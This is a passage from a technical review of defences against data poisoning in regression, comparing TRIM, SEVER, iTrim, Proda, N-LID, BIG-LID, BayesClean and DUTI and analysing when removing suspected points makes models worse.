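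A difference in training that has little to do with poison may explain Huber regression's losses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained the undefended model, TRIM and SEVER by gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps. They started the coefficients at zero and stopped after 30 steps on Loan, 40 on Heart Disease and Boston Housing, and 70 larger steps on Appliances. Huber regression could run for up to 10,000 iterations.

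Stopping early works rather like a penalty on large weights, because it keeps coefficients that the data determine poorly closer to zero. If a combination of the scaled inputs has a variance of only 0.1, the 30 steps on Loan move its coefficient less than half of the way from zero to the least squares value, while the 70 steps on Appliances move it at least three-quarters of the way. The undefended model therefore came closest to a full least squares fit on Appliances, which is also the dataset on which Huber regression did not do badly.

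That may be a coincidence, since Appliances also has by far the most training points per coefficient. Training an undefended least squares model for as long as Huber regression would settle this. If its error on clean data were also higher than the early-stopped model's, the longer training would explain part of Huber regression's loss of accuracy.

### Too much deletion or failed detection

When TRIM or SEVER deletes 40% of the data regardless of how much is poisoned, it is hard to tell whether any harm comes from failing to find the poison or from deleting many clean points along with it.

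The runs at 0% measure the second cause on its own. They also provide a check on the curves. The attack changes nothing at 0%, so on a given dataset each defence's curves for w = 1, 0.3 and 0.1 should start from the same gain.

The variance formula given earlier predicts that, with no poisoning, TRIM would make the model worse by amounts ranging from 1.2% on Appliances to 35% on Boston Housing. Stopping early probably makes the actual harm smaller.

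As the poisoned share rises, the same 40% leaves less room for unnecessary deletions. The next table assumes that the defence finds all the poison it can and then trims the clean points with the largest residuals. Its last column gives the predicted increase in Loan's test error compared with deleting only the poison.

| Poisoned share | Clean points deleted, at least | Predicted extra error on Loan |
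|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 17% |
| 7.5% | 35% | 14% |
| 15% | 29% | 11% |
| 22.5% | 23% | 7% |
| 30% | 14% | 4% |
| 37.5% | 4% | 1% |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that, in most cases, TRIM and SEVER do more harm when 37.5% of the data is poisoned than when the poisoned share is low. Unnecessary deletion alone would produce the reverse pattern. At 37.5%, deleting 40% of the data is nearly the right amount, so a large loss must come mainly from failing to find the poison. At 45%, deleting 40% cannot remove all the poison, but a perfect detector would still reduce the poisoned share of the remaining data to about 8%.

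The losses at low shares are harder to interpret, particularly for stealthy attacks. Suppose a model has an error of 1.00 on clean data, and deleting 40% of the points raises the error to 1.10 even when the deletions include every poisoned point. If a damaging attack raises the undefended error to 2.00, the defence has a gain of 45%. If a stealthy attack raises it only to 1.05, the gain is about −5%, even though the defence again removes every poisoned point. A negative gain at w = 0.1 therefore does not show that the defence missed poisoned points.

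Deleting too many clean points can make the surviving poison more harmful, and this effect doesn't appear in a run without poison. The difference between the loss under attack and the loss at 0% poisoning may therefore not be due entirely to failed detection.

An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Let the clean values follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let all the poison sit at 1, the distance at which the attack's detectability is lowest. The model predicts one number for every point, and the dataset is so large that the loss of precision is negligible. These are the results for TRIM:

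| Poisoned share | Undefended test error | Gain when TRIM deletes 40% | Gain when TRIM deletes exactly the poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.01 | −22% | −2% |
| 20% | 1.04 | −43% | −15% |
| 30% | 1.09 | −57% | −40% |
| 40% | 1.16 | −62% | −62% |

TRIM ends up deleting none of the poison in any of these cases. Without an attack, deleting 40% does no harm, because TRIM trims both tails equally and the prediction stays at 0. With 10% poison, deleting 40% moves the prediction from 0.10 to 0.48. TRIM keeps a narrow window of values around its current prediction, and the poison pulls that window upwards. As the window moves, TRIM deletes more low values, which moves the window further up.

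With the correct removal share, the window is wider and the prediction moves only from 0.10 to 0.17. Most of the harm at 10% poison therefore comes from setting the removal share to 40%, although this harm does not appear in the run with no poison. At higher poison shares, the failure to find the poison matters more, and at 40% the two settings are the same.

In this case, the attack does little harm without the defence. At 10%, the attack alone raises the error by 1%, while the attack and the defence together raise it by 23%. If the poison sat at 4 instead of 1, the undefended error would be 1.16, and TRIM would delete almost all of the poison with either setting, reducing the error by 14%.

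Carnerero Cano's doctoral thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (2024), introduced a measure called *poisonability* that helps to explain the difference between these two placements. It is the number of poisoned points at which the clean and the poisoned points have the same mean error under the poisoned model. With the poison at 1, the poisoned points have the lower mean error however few there are, whereas with the poison at 4 they have it only if they make up more than a third of the data.

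### What a run with the correct share would show

The missing experiment would repeat the 2026 tests with the same splits and poison, with TRIM and SEVER set to delete exactly as many points as were poisoned. It would also measure how many of the deleted points were poisoned.

The shares of 7.5% and 15% would be the most informative. If the stealthy attacks' negative gains disappeared at these shares, the losses would come from the 40% setting, and a defender who removes 5% or 10% of the data would have less reason to worry about them. If the gains stayed clearly negative, the defences would be failing to tell poison from clean data even under favourable conditions. The results should hardly change at 37.5%.

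Two existing experiments come close. In the artificial example where TRIM knew the exact number of poisoned points, it failed to detect them even though it did not delete too many points, but the example covers only a single line and shows no measured gain.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested SEVER with ridge regression on 3,084 real records from a drug-discovery database, with 410 inputs, and on 5,000 artificial points with 500 inputs. They added poison equal to at most 10% of the clean data and tuned it to escape several simpler filters, which delete points with large losses, large gradients or unusual inputs. SEVER and the simpler filters each ran for four rounds, and each round deleted half as many points as had been added. Each method therefore deleted about twice as many points as had been added, at most around 20% of the data.

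Most of the simpler methods still did worse than deleting nothing. Diakonikolas and colleagues say this happened because the filters deleted mostly good points, which increased the effect of the remaining poison. When they plotted the filters' scores with 10% poison, the poisoned points lay well within the range of the clean ones.

With 10% poison in the drug data, SEVER had an MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for the model trained without poison. SEVER's error also stayed fairly low when the attack was tuned against it. With very little poison, all the methods did better than the model trained on the original data, apparently because they removed a few natural outliers.

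These results show that a defence can backfire without deleting 40% of the data. They do not fully isolate the effect of failed detection, since the filters still deleted about twice as many points as were poisoned. The attack was also tuned to defeat specific filters, whereas the 2026 attack is meant to work without knowledge of the defence.

SEVER's good results here are consistent with its failures in 2026. Poison made up a much smaller share of the data here, and SEVER's scores separate poisoned points best when that share is small. SEVER also removed a share of the data that varied with the amount of poison, rather than a fixed 40%.

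No one appears to have published a replication of the 2026 experiments in which the share of data removed matches the share poisoned. Until then, the results at high poisoning shares are good evidence that TRIM and SEVER can fail to detect poison, while those at low shares mainly show the danger of deleting 40% of a dataset that contains little poison. A defender who runs the full test described earlier can try both the removal share planned for live use and one equal to the poisoned share. If only the planned share makes the model worse, deleting less data may fix the problem, but if both do, a different removal share is unlikely to help.

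## Neural-network regression

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units and can fit curved relations that a straight line cannot. Because of this flexibility, it can fit some poisoned points without changing its predictions elsewhere, which leaves a defence little damage to repair. It can also fit them so closely that a defence can no longer identify them by their residuals.

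There is much less evidence for neural networks than for linear models. Two studies, from 2020 and 2026, tested defences on regression networks, and a third, from 2021, used a simpler kind of nonlinear model. The studies measured how much error rose or fell, but most explanations for these changes are still inferences.

### Isolated and contradictory poison

Suppose that the dosing example used a model that joins the recorded doses with straight segments, and takes the average dose where several patients have the same weight. Most networks are smoother than this, so it is an extreme case. These are the test errors with no defence:

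| False records added to the five real patients | Straight line | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 |
| One 110 kg patient on 25 mg | 41 | 0.8 |
| One 70 kg patient on 65 mg | 25 | 46 |
| Two 70 kg patients on 65 mg | 73 | 81 |

The false 110 kg record does not worsen the flexible model's predictions for the five test patients, because the model bends towards it only above 90 kg. Removing the record therefore does not improve those predictions, while deleting the real 90 kg patient by mistake raises the test error from 0.8 to 23. With the false record included, however, the model would predict 35.5 mg for a 100 kg patient who needs 50 mg, and a test set without such patients would not reveal this error.

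The false record for a 70 kg patient conflicts with a real one, and no model can fit both. The straight line predicts doses that are 5 mg too high for everyone. The flexible model's prediction is too high only for the 70 kg patient, but by 15 mg, and squaring the errors makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

Müller and colleagues found a similar contrast with real data. They first tried StatP, an attack from a 2018 study by Jagielski and colleagues that sets every input to one end of its permitted range and the recorded value to the end furthest from the model's prediction. Poison equal to 10% of the clean data raised a network's error only from 0.051 to 0.055. Their explanation is that real records rarely have such extreme inputs, so a nonlinear model can fit both the poison and the clean data.

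Removing all of this poison and nothing else could have reduced the error by only about 7%. A defence that removed all the poison but also deleted enough clean points to raise the clean network's error by more than 8% would have made the model worse than using no defence.

The main text calls the two figures MSEs, but the supplement discusses mean absolute error, and it is unclear whether the test used only the Warfarin data or all 26 datasets. If 0.051 is an average MSE across the 26 datasets, it is about 17 times what most models achieved on clean data in the main tests. That would mean the network predicted poorly to begin with and had less accuracy to lose.

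The paper's Flip attack keeps the inputs of real records, so its poisoned points have different target values from nearby clean points. It harmed networks about as much as it harmed most other models. With 2% poison in the Warfarin data, the network's mean absolute error rose by 23%, from 10.05 to 12.33, compared with 29% for ridge regression. Perfect removal could have reduced the poisoned network's error by about 18%, so a defence could delete more clean points and still help.

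### Why residuals become a poor guide

In the flexible dosing model, a false 70 kg record and the real record it contradicts both have residuals of 15 mg, so the residuals don't show which to delete. Deleting the false record lowers the test error from 46 to 0.8, but deleting the real one raises it to 181.

With two false records, the flexible model predicts 55 mg at 70 kg, which gives the real patient a residual of 20 mg and the false records only 10 mg. If TRIM starts from this fit and must delete two records, it deletes the real patient and one false record, which raises the test error from 81 to 181. With a straight line, the false records have residuals of 21 mg and no real patient has one above 10 mg, so TRIM deletes both false records. Five of the seven records are real in both cases, but all five affect the straight line's prediction at 70 kg, while only the one at 70 kg affects the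 flexible model's.

A network that can fit every training point almost exactly causes a different problem. If the network memorises the random subset that TRIM starts with, its points have residuals near zero and most of the other points have larger ones. TRIM then keeps that subset and stops. Its deletions are random, so on average they leave the poisoned share unchanged. SEVER would also have little information for identifying poisoned points, because a point's gradient is proportional to its residual, and a network that has memorised all the data has residuals near zero.

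Stopping the training early prevents memorisation, but rare clean points may then look suspicious because the network has not learned them yet. A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose each group of points has its own on/off input and its own coefficient, which starts at zero. If a group makes up a share s of the training set, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 leaves this fraction of its original residual after t steps:

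$$(1-0.1\,s)^{t}$$

After 90 steps, a group that makes up 30% of the data keeps only 6% of its original residual, while a group that makes up 1% keeps 91%. If the large group is poison and the small one is clean, a defence that deletes the points with the largest residuals will probably delete the clean group first. After 10,000 steps both residuals are practically zero, so they no longer help to find the poison.

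Putting all inputs on the same scale speeds up learning for a rare category with its own column, but not necessarily for a rare combination of ordinary inputs. None of the three studies tested whether networks lose rare clean points in this way. It is also unknown how much poison it takes for a network's clean points to have larger errors than the poisoned ones, because Carnerero Cano worked out that threshold only for linear regression.

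TRIM's theoretical guarantees are also weaker for networks. Training a network does not always find the best fit to the points kept, so TRIM's loss can rise from one round to the next. A network that has memorised most of the clean training points can satisfy the bound on TRIM's error and still predict badly for new patients.

### BIG-LID and the cost of deletion

In *Closing the BIG-LID*, Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues (2021) tested defences on ridge regression fitted to inputs that had been passed through fixed nonlinear functions. This model can fit curves, as a neural network can, but it is trained like a linear model.

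The attack copies clean points and moves each copy, up to a set distance, in the direction that most increases the error. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, the undefended model's error rose by 7.4% on Appliances, 24.4% on House and 28.8% on Heart Disease. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than no defence in most of the tests, which poisoned between 0% and 10% of the data. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give exact figures for how much worse the defences did.

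Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that Huber regression and RANSAC failed because they were designed for random errors, and that TRIM failed because it deleted clean points. They don't report which points TRIM deleted, so this remains a hypothesis. Their work on their own defence, BIG-LID, provides more direct evidence about deletion. BIG-LID works as follows:

1. Fit the model, and select the training points whose small changes would most affect the error on a validation set.
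2. Calculate each selected point's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure based on the distances to its nearest neighbours.
3. Split the selected points into two groups by LID, and add the points that probably belong to the high group to a list of suspects.
4. Give every suspect the same low weight, refit the model and repeat. At the end, return the weighted model with the lowest validation error.

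If r₁ to r_k are the distances to a point's k nearest neighbours and r_max is the largest of them, the estimate is

$$\text{LID}=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}$$

A point with neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.7. An isolated point with neighbours at 11, 12, 13 and 14 has a LID of 8.5, because its neighbours are all about equally far away. The first step is needed because poisoned points are usually too few to show up as a separate group in the whole training set.

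By the 80th round, the list of suspected points included more than half of the poisoned points and a relatively small percentage of the clean ones. But if 10% of the data is poisoned, there are nine clean points for every poisoned one, so a list with half of the poisoned points and 5.6% of the clean ones would contain about as many clean points as poisoned ones.

Weerasinghe and colleagues found that deleting the suspected points raised the MSE overall, so they reduced the points' weights instead. They conclude that losing clean points can do more harm than removing poison does good, particularly when the data contain little redundancy. Their study comes closest of the three to measuring the harm from deletion, but they don't report how much the MSE rose.

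BIG-LID kept the increase in error below 5% on House and Appliances when 6% of the data was poisoned. However, it uses a validation set both to select influential points and to choose the final model. If that set was free of poison, BIG-LID had an advantage over TRIM, which uses no validation data.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also tried an attack that penalises high LID values. With 10% poison, it raised the error by less than 1% on all three datasets. They attribute this to the attacker's calculations becoming unreliable, because a point's nearest neighbours change as it moves. The attack's small effect is therefore weak evidence that BIG-LID would withstand other attacks. LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so a poisoned point in a tight cluster can have the same LID as an ordinary point. For example, one with neighbours at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has an LID of 1.7, the same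 as the ordinary point above. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by placing poisoned points close together.

In another test, they found that the attack did less damage as the penalty on large weights increased. They reason that a heavier penalty makes the model more linear, and conclude that nonlinear models are easier to attack. But a heavy penalty also limits how far poison can move the weights of a linear model, so the test does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity. Their conclusion is still compatible with the network's resistance to StatP, because the 2021 attack kept its poison close to real records instead of placing it alone at extreme inputs.

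### The 2026 tests on small networks

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimised their stealthy attack against networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 8 units, on the Loan and Heart Disease data. TRIM and SEVER again deleted 40% of the training points. Counting the constant terms, the models had these sizes:

| Dataset | Training points | Points left after deleting 40% | Coefficients in the linear model | Weights in the network |
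|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 3,361 | 2,017 | 89 | 3,121 |
| Heart Disease | 1,599 | 959 | 29 | 1,201 |

Both networks had fewer weights than training points before the deletion and more afterwards. This suggests that losing clean points could harm a network more than a linear model. The difference is smaller than the number of weights implies, however, because training stopped after 90 steps on Loan and 100 on Heart Disease, which probably left the networks far less flexible than their size would allow. The variance formula for linear models does not apply to these networks.

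Most of the defences did poorly when the attack gave some weight to concealment. On the Loan dataset, TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER had lower gains overall for the network than for the linear model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues plot the gains without listing values, and they make no such comparison for Heart Disease. Where the gains were negative, a lower starting error cannot explain the network's larger percentage losses, because the undefended network had a higher error than the undefended linear model.

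Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take that higher error as a sign that networks are more vulnerable to poisoning, but a higher error does not necessarily mean greater vulnerability. In the Warfarin results from 2020, the network had a higher error than ridge regression both before and after the attack, but its error rose by a smaller percentage. To compare vulnerability, an evaluator needs to measure how much each model's error rises from its level on clean data.

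Three other differences make the Loan comparison hard to interpret:

- The attack was optimised separately against each type of model, so the network and the linear model did not face the same poison.
- The network trained for 90 steps and the linear model for 30. Both could have responded differently to deletion if they had trained for longer.
- The study lists only one group of settings for Huber regression and does not explain how the method was adapted to networks. If the defended model was linear, its gain would combine the effect of the defence with the effect of replacing the network.

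As with the linear models, the runs with no poison would help separate the error caused by deleting data from the error caused by failing to find the poison. Networks also need repeated runs with different starting weights, since two networks trained on the same data can differ in error by chance.

No test of these defences on larger regression networks appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is the amount of computation that strong attacks need. The optimised attack from 2018 requires solving a system of equations, and Müller and colleagues note that the solving time grows with the cube of the number of weights. Going from the linear Loan model to the small network would multiply that time by about 43,000. The 2026 attack avoids that system by tracing each poisoned point's effect back through a limited number of training steps, but it also needs more computation as networks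 grow.

A defender with a larger network therefore has to test the defence directly. Flip is a practical attack to start with, because it needs no access to the model and its poison contradicts real records. If TRIM gives about the same test error as random removal and barely changes the share of poisoned points, the network may be memorising whichever points TRIM starts with.

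## Repairs and whether they avoid the harm

TRIM can make a model worse by deleting the wrong number of points, by getting stuck near a bad first fit, or by relying on residuals that the poison has distorted. Each repair below addresses only some of these failures, so a defender needs to know which failure is likely before choosing a repair.

### Estimating how much to delete

Müller and colleagues designed iTrim for defenders who do not know how much of their data is poisoned. It relies on a bend in the training loss, which falls sharply as the defender deletes conspicuous poison and then only slightly as the defender deletes clean points.

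1. Choose the largest plausible amount of poison, as a percentage of the clean data, and spread several guesses evenly between zero and that maximum. With a maximum of 14% and six guesses, these are 0%, 2.8%, 5.6%, 8.4%, 11.2% and 14%.
2. Run TRIM with each guess, fit the model to the points it keeps, and record the training loss.
3. Find the lowest guess at which the loss differs from the loss at the previous guess by less than a threshold. Müller and colleagues use 0.001, after scaling inputs and recorded values to lie between 0 and 1.
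4. Delete the points that TRIM selects for that guess.

These are the mean absolute errors on the Warfarin data with 2% poison:

| Model | Clean data | Poisoned, undefended | Poisoned, after iTrim | Defence gain in this measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 23% |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | 1% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | 23% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | 24% |
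| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | 20% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | 23% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | 11% |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 23% |

No model did worse than its undefended version by this measure. Huber regression gave about 0.3% fewer acceptable doses after iTrim than with the poison left in, but a difference that small may be due to chance.

The rule in step 3 tends to delete slightly too much. With 2% poison, the loss falls sharply between the guesses of 0% and 2.8%, so iTrim cannot choose 2.8%. It chooses 5.6%, where the loss has stopped changing much, and deletes 5.3% of the training set. Müller and colleagues write that the maximum can be as large as the defender likes, but a larger maximum widens the steps between the six guesses. With a maximum of 50%, iTrim would delete about 17% of the same data.

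The threshold also relies on clean points lying close to the model's predictions. Most models in these tests had an MSE of about 0.003 on clean data. At that level of Gaussian noise, the first step lowers the loss by only about 0.0005, so iTrim stops after deleting 2.7% of the data. If the clean MSE were 0.02, almost every step would lower the loss by more than 0.001, and iTrim would delete 12.3% of a dataset with no poison in it, the same as TRIM with a guess of 14%.

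Stealthy poison may leave no bend in the training error. In the earlier example with a hundred values, 30% of them poisoned, the error kept falling as TRIM deleted up to 40% of the data. Nothing marks 30% as the right place to stop, because TRIM deletes clean values throughout. If the noise is low and the poison lies no further from the line than typical clean points, the loss is nearly flat from the start, so iTrim stops too early. It deletes 2.7% of the data and leaves a model much like the undefended one.

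Müller and colleagues tested iTrim only against Flip, whose poison contradicts real records and so tends to produce a clear bend. The Warfarin results are good evidence of how iTrim handles that kind of attack, but little evidence of how it handles stealthy ones.

### Escaping a bad first fit

Proda is a defence that fits many small groups of points in the hope that at least one contains no poison. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, describe these steps:

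1. Draw many random groups of g points and fit a line to each.
2. For each line, keep the points closest to it, as many as there are clean points.
3. Refit the model to the points just kept and calculate their MSE.
4. Return the set with the lowest MSE.

As with RANSAC's samples, the chance that a group is entirely clean is about (1 − ε)^g. Proda draws enough groups, G, to make the chance of having no clean group negligible:

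$$\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{g}\right)^{G}\le 10^{-5}$$

In the dosing example with the false weight, ten random pairs of records are enough for Proda to delete the false record, because a line through any two real patients' records leaves the false one furthest away. TRIM fails in the same example from five of its six possible starts.

Like RANSAC, Proda becomes impractical with many inputs, because it needs larger groups. These are the numbers of groups needed for the datasets in the 2026 study of stealthy attacks, if 40% of the points are poisoned:

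| Dataset | Smallest usable group | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 14 | 15,000 |
| Appliances | 17 | 68,000 |
| Heart Disease | 29 | 31 million |
| Loan | 89 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The 2026 study ran Proda with groups of five points to limit computing time. Much like TRIM and SEVER, Proda did well when a small share of the data was poisoned and worse when the share was large. But five points are too few to determine the coefficients for any of these datasets, so the result is weak evidence about how Proda performs with large enough groups.

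Wen and colleagues' own tests do not show whether Proda avoids the harm either. The tests used only the first three to eight inputs of each dataset, and they appear to measure error on the points Proda kept rather than on new data. On the bike-sharing data, for example, the MSE was 0.015 without poison and about 10⁻¹⁹ after Proda. As the earlier examples showed, a model can have a low error on the retained points and still be worse.

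Even with unlimited computing time, Proda would not prevent clean points from looking worse than poisoned ones. Like TRIM, it ranks its candidates by the error on the points kept, so on the hundred values it would also delete 30 clean values and no poison.

### Bringing clean points back

Refitting after trimming recovers precision lost by deleting clean points. TRIM omits this step, which is called reweighting. The defender uses the trimmed fit to estimate the standard deviation of the noise, readmits every point within about 2.58 standard deviations of the fit, and refits the model. The estimate needs a correction because the points that survive trimming have unusually small residuals. After 40% trimming of Gaussian data, the standard deviation of the remaining residuals is only 46% of the true value.

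For clean Gaussian data, trimming 40% multiplies the variance of the coefficients by 7.8, and a single refit brings this factor down to about 1.13. The refit also reduces the predicted loss from trimming 40% of the data, from 35% to 0.7% for Boston Housing and from 17% to 0.3% for Loan.

High-efficiency robust estimators work on the same principle. MM-estimation, the best known, starts from a fit that resists outliers and keeps that fit's estimate of the noise level. It then improves the coefficients with a loss function that gives little or no weight to very large residuals. On clean Gaussian data, the usual setting is 95% as efficient as least squares, so the variance of its coefficients is about 1.05 times as large.

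Neither approach can identify poison that resembles clean data. On the hundred values, refitting after TRIM restores all 30 deleted values, so the prediction returns to 0.45, the same as with no defense. The gain rises from −79% to zero, but all the poison remains in the data.

Refitting is less effective when the poison forms a large, tight cluster. In the invented case where clean values are Gaussian and all the poison sits one standard deviation above their mean, the gains are:

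| Poisoned share | TRIM deleting 40% | The same, followed by one refit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −22% | −0.7% |
| 20% | −43% | −4% |
| 30% | −57% | −16% |
| 40% | −62% | −41% |

At 10%, refitting removes nearly all the harm. At 40%, most of the points that TRIM keeps are identical poisoned values, so the estimated noise is less than half the true value. This makes the cut-off too tight to readmit many of the clean points on the far side.

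### Judging points by their neighbours

Weights that do not depend on the fitted line avoid the feedback between fitting and deleting. Weerasinghe and colleagues proposed such a method, N-LID, a year before BIG-LID. It compares a point's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) with the average for its nearest neighbours:

$$\text{N-LID}(x)=\frac{\text{average LID of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x}{\text{LID of } x}$$

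A value near 1 means that a point's surroundings look much like its neighbours' surroundings. Poisoned points tended to have higher values in the tests, although the two groups overlapped. The method rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and gives a point with rescaled value v this weight:

$$1-\sqrt{2v-v^2}$$

The weight falls quickly, from 1 at v = 0 to 0.56 at v = 0.1 and 0.13 at v = 0.5. If the values were spread evenly, this weighting would lose as much precision as deleting about half of the data at random. That is much less than repeated trimming loses on the same scale, because the weights do not change as the line moves.

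Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this rule in their retest of the 2018 defences, described earlier. They also tried a version that knows how N-LID is distributed among poisoned and clean points, which a real defender would have to guess. These are the gains:

| Dataset | N-LID, aggressive attack | N-LID, milder attack | With known distributions, aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 67% | 68% | 87% |
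| Loan | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| OMNeT | −0.3% | 4% | 21% |
| Grid | 3% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Machine | 76% | 77% | 81% |

N-LID performed worse than the undefended model in one of ten tests, and by a much smaller margin than TRIM did in the same test. Without an attack, N-LID and the other defences in the retest did little harm, which Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute to redundancy in the data. They also applied the version of N-LID with known distributions to a neural network, whose error hardly rose as the poisoned share increased to 20%. The attack in that test was designed for ridge regression, so it may have been weaker than one designed for the network.

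N-LID is defined using only a point's inputs, so it would probably miss Flip, which attaches false values to the inputs of real records. Like BIG-LID, it might also miss poison in a tight cluster. It could also give a rare but genuine patient a low weight because the patient's record has unusual surroundings in the data.

### Rejecting points by predictive uncertainty

BayesClean, the defence proposed in the 2026 study of stealthy attacks, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible predictions instead of a single number. It rejects points that fall too far from the middle of that range. Users don't have to specify what share of the points to remove or supply trusted data.

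The width of the range depends on the predictive variance, which has two terms:

$$\sigma_*^2=\hat\sigma^2+x^{\top}\Sigma x$$

The first term, σ̂², is the estimated noise in the recorded values. The second term comes from uncertainty about the coefficients, which Σ describes, and x is the point's inputs. When the data outweigh the model's prior assumptions, the second term is approximately σ̂² times the point's leverage.

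BayesClean estimates the noise from the squared residuals of all the training points. Poison far from the clean data enlarges those residuals, which increases the first term and, through it, the second. This widens the range, so BayesClean rejects fewer points and clean points on the far side are more likely to be kept.

Stealthy poison does not always have this effect. Suppose clean values have a standard deviation of 1 and all the poison sits at a distance a from their mean. The estimated noise rises only if

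$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a^2>1$$

Poison at one standard deviation therefore never widens the range. With 40% poison at that distance, the estimated variance falls from 1.00 to 0.84.

#### The printed rule and its cut-off

The published rule accepts a point with recorded value y if

$$|y|\le|\mu+c\,\sigma_*|$$

where μ is the prediction and c is the cut-off. This does not describe a range around the prediction. If μ is 2, σ* is 1 and c is 0.5, the rule accepts every value from −2.5 to 2.5, including values far below the prediction. If μ is −2, it accepts only values from −1.5 to 1.5, so it rejects a point that matches the prediction exactly. The study scales its data to have a mean of about zero, so many predictions would be negative.

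The accompanying description refers to an interval around the prediction, which suggests the intended rule is |y − μ| ≤ cσ*. Users of BayesClean should check which rule the code applies, because the two rules can delete very different points.

The experiments used a cut-off of 0.5. BayesClean can set aside points between this and an outer cut-off of 1.5 for inspection, but the experiments rejected them too. With the two-sided rule, a cut-off of 0.5 rejects about 62% of clean Gaussian points. The study's description of its results gives no separate figure for the harm from rejecting clean points when there is no attack.

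BayesClean may do less harm than one would expect from removing 62% of the points, because it rejects points once instead of repeatedly. For a single round, the formula gives a variance multiplier of about 1.2, compared with 2.6 if the same share were deleted at random. The predicted loss without an attack is about 1% on Boston Housing and 0.5% on Loan. These figures assume Gaussian noise and a correct linear model.

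The same property can limit how much BayesClean repairs. In the invented case with Gaussian values and poison at one standard deviation, the two-sided rule rejects every poisoned point at poison shares from 10% to 40%, but the gain is only 0.1% at the lowest share and 1.8% at the highest. BayesClean avoids TRIM's losses here, but it leaves nearly all of the damage because the poison has already moved the centre of the window and the remaining clean values average close to that centre.

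BayesClean does better when the clean data have little noise. In the dosing example with the false weight, BayesClean with a cut-off of 0.5 and no prior assumptions rejects the false record and the real patients who weigh 80 and 90 kg. The other three patients lie close enough to the clean line to recover most of its slope, so test error falls from 41 to 0.75. But with a cut-off of 1, BayesClean rejects only the 90 kg patient, and test error rises to 71. It keeps the false record because that record's high leverage widens its own range.

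#### Results on real data

The linear tests compared BayesClean with TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI, a method that uses trusted data. BayesClean's gain was more stable than those of most other defences and sometimes grew as the share of poisoned data rose. It outperformed most of them when more than about 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, even under stealthy attacks. It was only competitive at low shares and against conspicuous attacks.

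TRIM, SEVER and Proda had to delete 40% of the data in every test, so some of BayesClean's advantage may come from their settings. Where their own gains are negative, outperforming them doesn't show that BayesClean's gain is positive. In the artificial example where TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points and still missed some, BayesClean filtered out the poisoned points even at a 30% poisoning rate.

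BayesClean was also competitive in most of the neural-network tests, particularly when the attack was stealthy and the poisoned share was high. But the study reports negative gains in these tests and concludes that neural networks are harder to defend. It plots the gains without listing their values, and its discussion does not identify which defences had negative gains.

A linear filter could itself make a network less accurate. In the earlier example of a relation that bends at an input of 0.8, rejecting points more than 0.5 above or below the straight-line fit removes every point with an input above about 0.88. A network could have fitted those points, but they are no longer in its training data.

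### Using a few trusted points

Trusted points can help when the other data do not show which points are false. DUTI (debugging using trusted items) looks for small changes to the recorded training values that would make the fitted model agree with the trusted points, and treats the points that need the largest changes as the most suspicious. For the hundred values, even a few trusted values could show that −1 is common in the clean data.

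The 2026 study gave DUTI trusted points equal to about 3% of each training set:

| Dataset | Trusted points | Coefficients in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 101 | 89 |
| Heart Disease | 48 | 29 |
| Boston Housing | 8 | 14 |
| Appliances | 296 | 17 |

DUTI performed well in the linear tests except on Boston Housing, the only dataset with fewer trusted points than coefficients. That may explain the poor result, since many different models can fit the eight trusted points exactly. The study describes DUTI's performance there as poor but doesn't report whether it was worse than the undefended model's.

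A defender with trusted data should also fit a model to the trusted points alone, because a more complicated defence is worth using only if it beats that model. On Appliances, according to the variance formula, 296 clean points would give an error only about 6% above the noise that no model can predict. On Loan, 101 points are too few to fit 89 coefficients well, so the trusted points are more useful for correcting or checking a model than for fitting one on their own.

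### Matching the repair to the failure

Many random starts and a final refit are sensible additions to TRIM for a linear model, because they need little compute and no trusted data. They do not solve the problem that removing suspected points can make the model worse. If a large group of poisoned points may lie close to the clean data, the defender needs trusted points or a method that does not rank points by their residuals alone.

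| Failure | Repair to try first | Main requirement | Result against the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown amount of conspicuous poison | iTrim | Low noise in the clean data | No loss in mean absolute error for any of seven Warfarin models |
| Bad first fit, few inputs | Proda, or TRIM with many starts | An upper limit on the poisoned share | Unclear for Proda, because the tests used unsuitable groups or errors |
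| Too many clean points deleted | Refitting or MM-estimation | A good estimate of the noise | Refitting can still leave a loss if poison forms a large cluster |
| Poison with unusual inputs, many inputs | N-LID | Poison with unusual surroundings | One loss in ten tests, of 0.3% |
| Large share of stealthy poison, linear model | BayesClean | A two-sided rule and a tested cut-off | More stable than most defences, but its cost without an attack needs measuring |
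| Poison that the data alone cannot reveal | DUTI or another use of trusted points | Preferably more trusted points than coefficients | Good on three of four datasets, poor on Boston Housing |
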